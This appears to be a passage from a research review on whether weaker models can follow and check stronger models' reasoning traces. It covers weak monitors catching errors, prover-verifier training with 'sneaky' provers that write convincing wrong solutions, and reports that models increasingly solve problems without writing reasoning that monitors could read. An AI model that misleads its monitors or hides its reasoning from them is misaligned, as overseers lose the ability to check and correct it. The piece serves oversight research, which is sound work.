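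The transfer utility ranking looks more reliable because the two weak models produced nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The order also stayed similar when the researchers counted only the text before the correct answer first appeared, so the measure doesn't just reward early answers.

The ranking also partly matches the distillation results. The two GPT-OSS models were among the worst teachers in one comparison, while QwQ-32B, which ranked fourth here, was usually a good one. The advantage of longer traces fits the experiment in which a concise teacher's student did worse. But Roytburg and colleagues didn't train any students, so nobody has directly tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a model teaches.

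Ordinary training may do little to encourage legibility. Developers use reward models to score responses during training, but on problems that all twelve models had solved, these scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility.

### Finding mistakes in a trace

Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether a trace was correct. Some of the wrong traces were the strong models' own failures on problems that most of the strong models got wrong. For others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

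A monitor's precision is the share of the traces it flags that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong traces that it flags. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high. The table shows Phi-3-Mini's average F1 as a monitor, followed by the correlation between each strong model's transfer utility and the monitor's results on that model's traces.

| Task and type of error | F1 | Correlation with precision | Correlation with recall | Correlation with F1 | With F1, adjusted for length |
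|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, inserted | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, natural | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Logic, inserted | 0.35 | 0.82 | −0.32 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Logic, natural | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Science, inserted | 0.27 | 0.77 | −0.36 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Science, natural | 0.23 | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

In mathematics, the monitor did better with the more legible models. It caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's own errors and 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The rates for inserted errors were much closer, at 83%, 88% and 77% respectively. The models' own errors didn't all come from the same problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's may have been harder to spot for reasons other than legibility.

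Phi-3-Mini solved only 21% of the mathematics problems unaided, but its balanced accuracy as a monitor was 86.5% for inserted errors and 79.3% for natural ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's success rates on right and wrong traces, so guessing gives 50%. This result is encouraging for oversight, which depends on checking being easier than solving.

In logic, more legible traces led to fewer false alarms but didn't help the monitor find more of the inserted errors. In science, the monitor did little better than guess, and transfer utility was not reliably related to its performance after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the monitor lacked the factual knowledge to check the claims. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest transfer utility in science too, but Phi-3-Mini caught none of its natural errors.

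A monitor also needs some minimum ability. Llama-3.2-1B was no better than chance at checking mathematics, and it caught fewer inserted errors in the traces of more legible models. Even for the better monitors, the link between legibility and error detection is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that training a model to write more legible traces would make its errors easier to find.

### Following the reasoning or copying the answer

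A complete trace usually contains the answer, so a weak model can succeed by copying that answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, separated copying from reasoning. They divided each trace written by three stronger models into ten parts and gave growing portions to four weaker models. The weaker model had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning first in the other.

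When given complete traces, the readers almost matched the models that wrote the traces. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Yet one reader, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 16% of the AIME problems on its own, compared with 70% to 84% for the stronger models.

Much of this success was copying. When readers had to answer immediately on AIME, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.11% came before that point. The readers could probably have solved some of these problems unaided, but Cheng, Chen and colleagues also examined 494 cases where the reader failed without help and succeeded before the answer appeared. In about half of them, the trace had supplied a general approach, such as a useful equation or a way to divide the problem into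 cases, and in nearly all the rest it had supplied intermediate results.

Copying mattered less on the other tasks. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, readers that had to answer immediately were often right before the trace gave the answer, because they could use their own knowledge. A ZebraLogic answer has many components, and readers could take these from the trace one by one. When they first got a puzzle right, readers that had to answer immediately had seen 83% of the components on average, compared with 38% for those allowed to reason.

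If a monitor reaches the same answer as a strong model, that is weak evidence that it followed the model's reasoning, because it may have copied the answer from the trace. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tried to prevent copying by having another model remove explicit statements of the answer from each trace. They gave the traces to five reasoning models, with 100 questions that required calculating a medical value from a patient's notes. With a shared trace, the models gave the same answer 66% of the time, up from 25%, but some of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

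Bad traces also misled better models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own reasoning but 24% with a trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model improved from 14% to 34% with a trace from QwQ-32B. The models followed the reasoning they were given, whether or not it was sound. That can help a student model, but it could lead a monitor to accept bad reasoning. The test may exaggerate this danger, because Pal and colleagues put each trace where the model's own reasoning would normally go. A monitor told to look for mistakes might be harder to mislead.

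Using several monitors doesn't fully solve the problem if they all read the same trace. Cheng, Chen and colleagues tested whether agreement among readers could show that a partial trace was sufficient. On AIME, stopping once four readers gave the same immediate answer lowered accuracy by 11.9 points relative to the stronger models' own scores. Waiting until the readers agreed at two consecutive points in the trace removed the loss, but by then the trace usually contained the answer. The readers could still agree on a wrong answer if the trace led them to it.

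People may prefer traces that other models can follow easily. In a small study by Pal and colleagues, 15 computer science and healthcare researchers gave higher ratings to traces that produced more agreement between models. But the study compared only four sources of traces, and participants rated how clear the reasoning seemed without having to find errors in it.

### Training a model to be checkable

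Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while making its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though many were still correct. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training continued.

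RL doesn't always have this effect. Pal and colleagues found that after two small models were trained with RL on medical calculations, their traces led other models to agree with each other more. For one of the two, though, the other models' accuracy didn't improve.

Kirchner and colleagues addressed the loss of legibility with a prover-verifier game, an idea that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The prover is a strong model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a weaker model that estimates whether they are correct. A prover is checkable if two conditions hold:

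- Completeness: the prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a similar model that is trying to fool it.

No real model meets these conditions perfectly, so the training is meant to bring the models closer to them over several rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. RL then trains the prover both to write correct solutions that convince the verifier (its helpful role) and to write convincing wrong ones (its "sneaky" role). The next verifier trains on examples from both roles, so it should become harder to fool.

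The reward compares each solution with others for the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives three helpful solutions scores of 4, 1 and 1, an average of 2. The two below-average solutions each get a reward of −1, whether or not they are correct. The solution that scored 4 gets a reward of 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The largest penalty therefore goes to a wrong solution with a high score. A correct solution with a below-average score gets no credit for being correct, which may be one reason the method reduces accuracy.

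The helpful prover became more accurate over the training rounds, and contractors became better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as they had been before training. This is better evidence than a test with model readers alone, because the verifier in training was a small model and human judges also benefited.

But the prover remained less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee later put the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and contractors got worse at spotting them, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

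The method worked only when the gap between prover and verifier was neither too large nor too small. Training went well when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. When the two used equal computing power, the prover was accurate but its solutions were also hard to follow, possibly because it could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues note that different training settings might have given better results at these extremes. If the lower limit is real, a very weak overseer may not be able to use this method to make a much stronger model's solutions easy to follow.

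### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form a weak verifier can check, without changing the answer.

If the solver is wrong, a translator that makes the solver's answer convincing would mislead the verifier. The training therefore penalises the translator for making a wrong answer more convincing than average. Like Kirchner and colleagues' method, this requires known answers during training.

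Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B-chat for the solver and the translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for the verifier. The table shows accuracy on school math problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of separating solving from translating, because the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They infer better legibility from the translations generally becoming shorter and more structured, which is not enough to show that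 a reader would catch more errors.

A translation of the original trace can help an overseer decide whether an answer is right, but it may not show how the solver reached it, so a monitor looking for bad intentions still needs a faithful trace.

### Reasoning that no longer appears in the trace

Monitoring a reasoning trace works only if the model writes its reasoning there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such monitoring offers a unique opportunity for AI safety, partly because models need written text as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. How long the opportunity lasts depends on how hard a task models can do without writing anything down.

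In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that existing oversight techniques largely worked, but warned that some of the properties they relied on, including text-based reasoning, might not last. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of these properties were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

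One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Difficulty was the estimated time a strong competition student would need to solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

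The change seems to come partly from ordinary progress in pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without a trace when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text more accurately. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Developers can't easily avoid this side effect, because they pursue lower perplexity to make models more capable overall. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models improve.

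AISI's mathematics result doesn't show that traces have already become less complete, because a model that can solve a problem without writing its steps may still write them when allowed to. Outside researchers can't easily check this for closed models. Roytburg and colleagues left those models out of their study because only summaries of the traces were available.

If strong models start leaving out the steps they no longer need to write, students will have less reasoning to learn from and monitors will have less to check. Distillation from such traces might resemble training on summaries, which transferred much less ability than full traces did. A translator could still write an argument for the final answer, and for a mathematical proof that might be all an overseer needs. Such an argument would be much less useful for finding out why a model took a particular action, since the translator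 would have to guess at reasons the model never wrote down.
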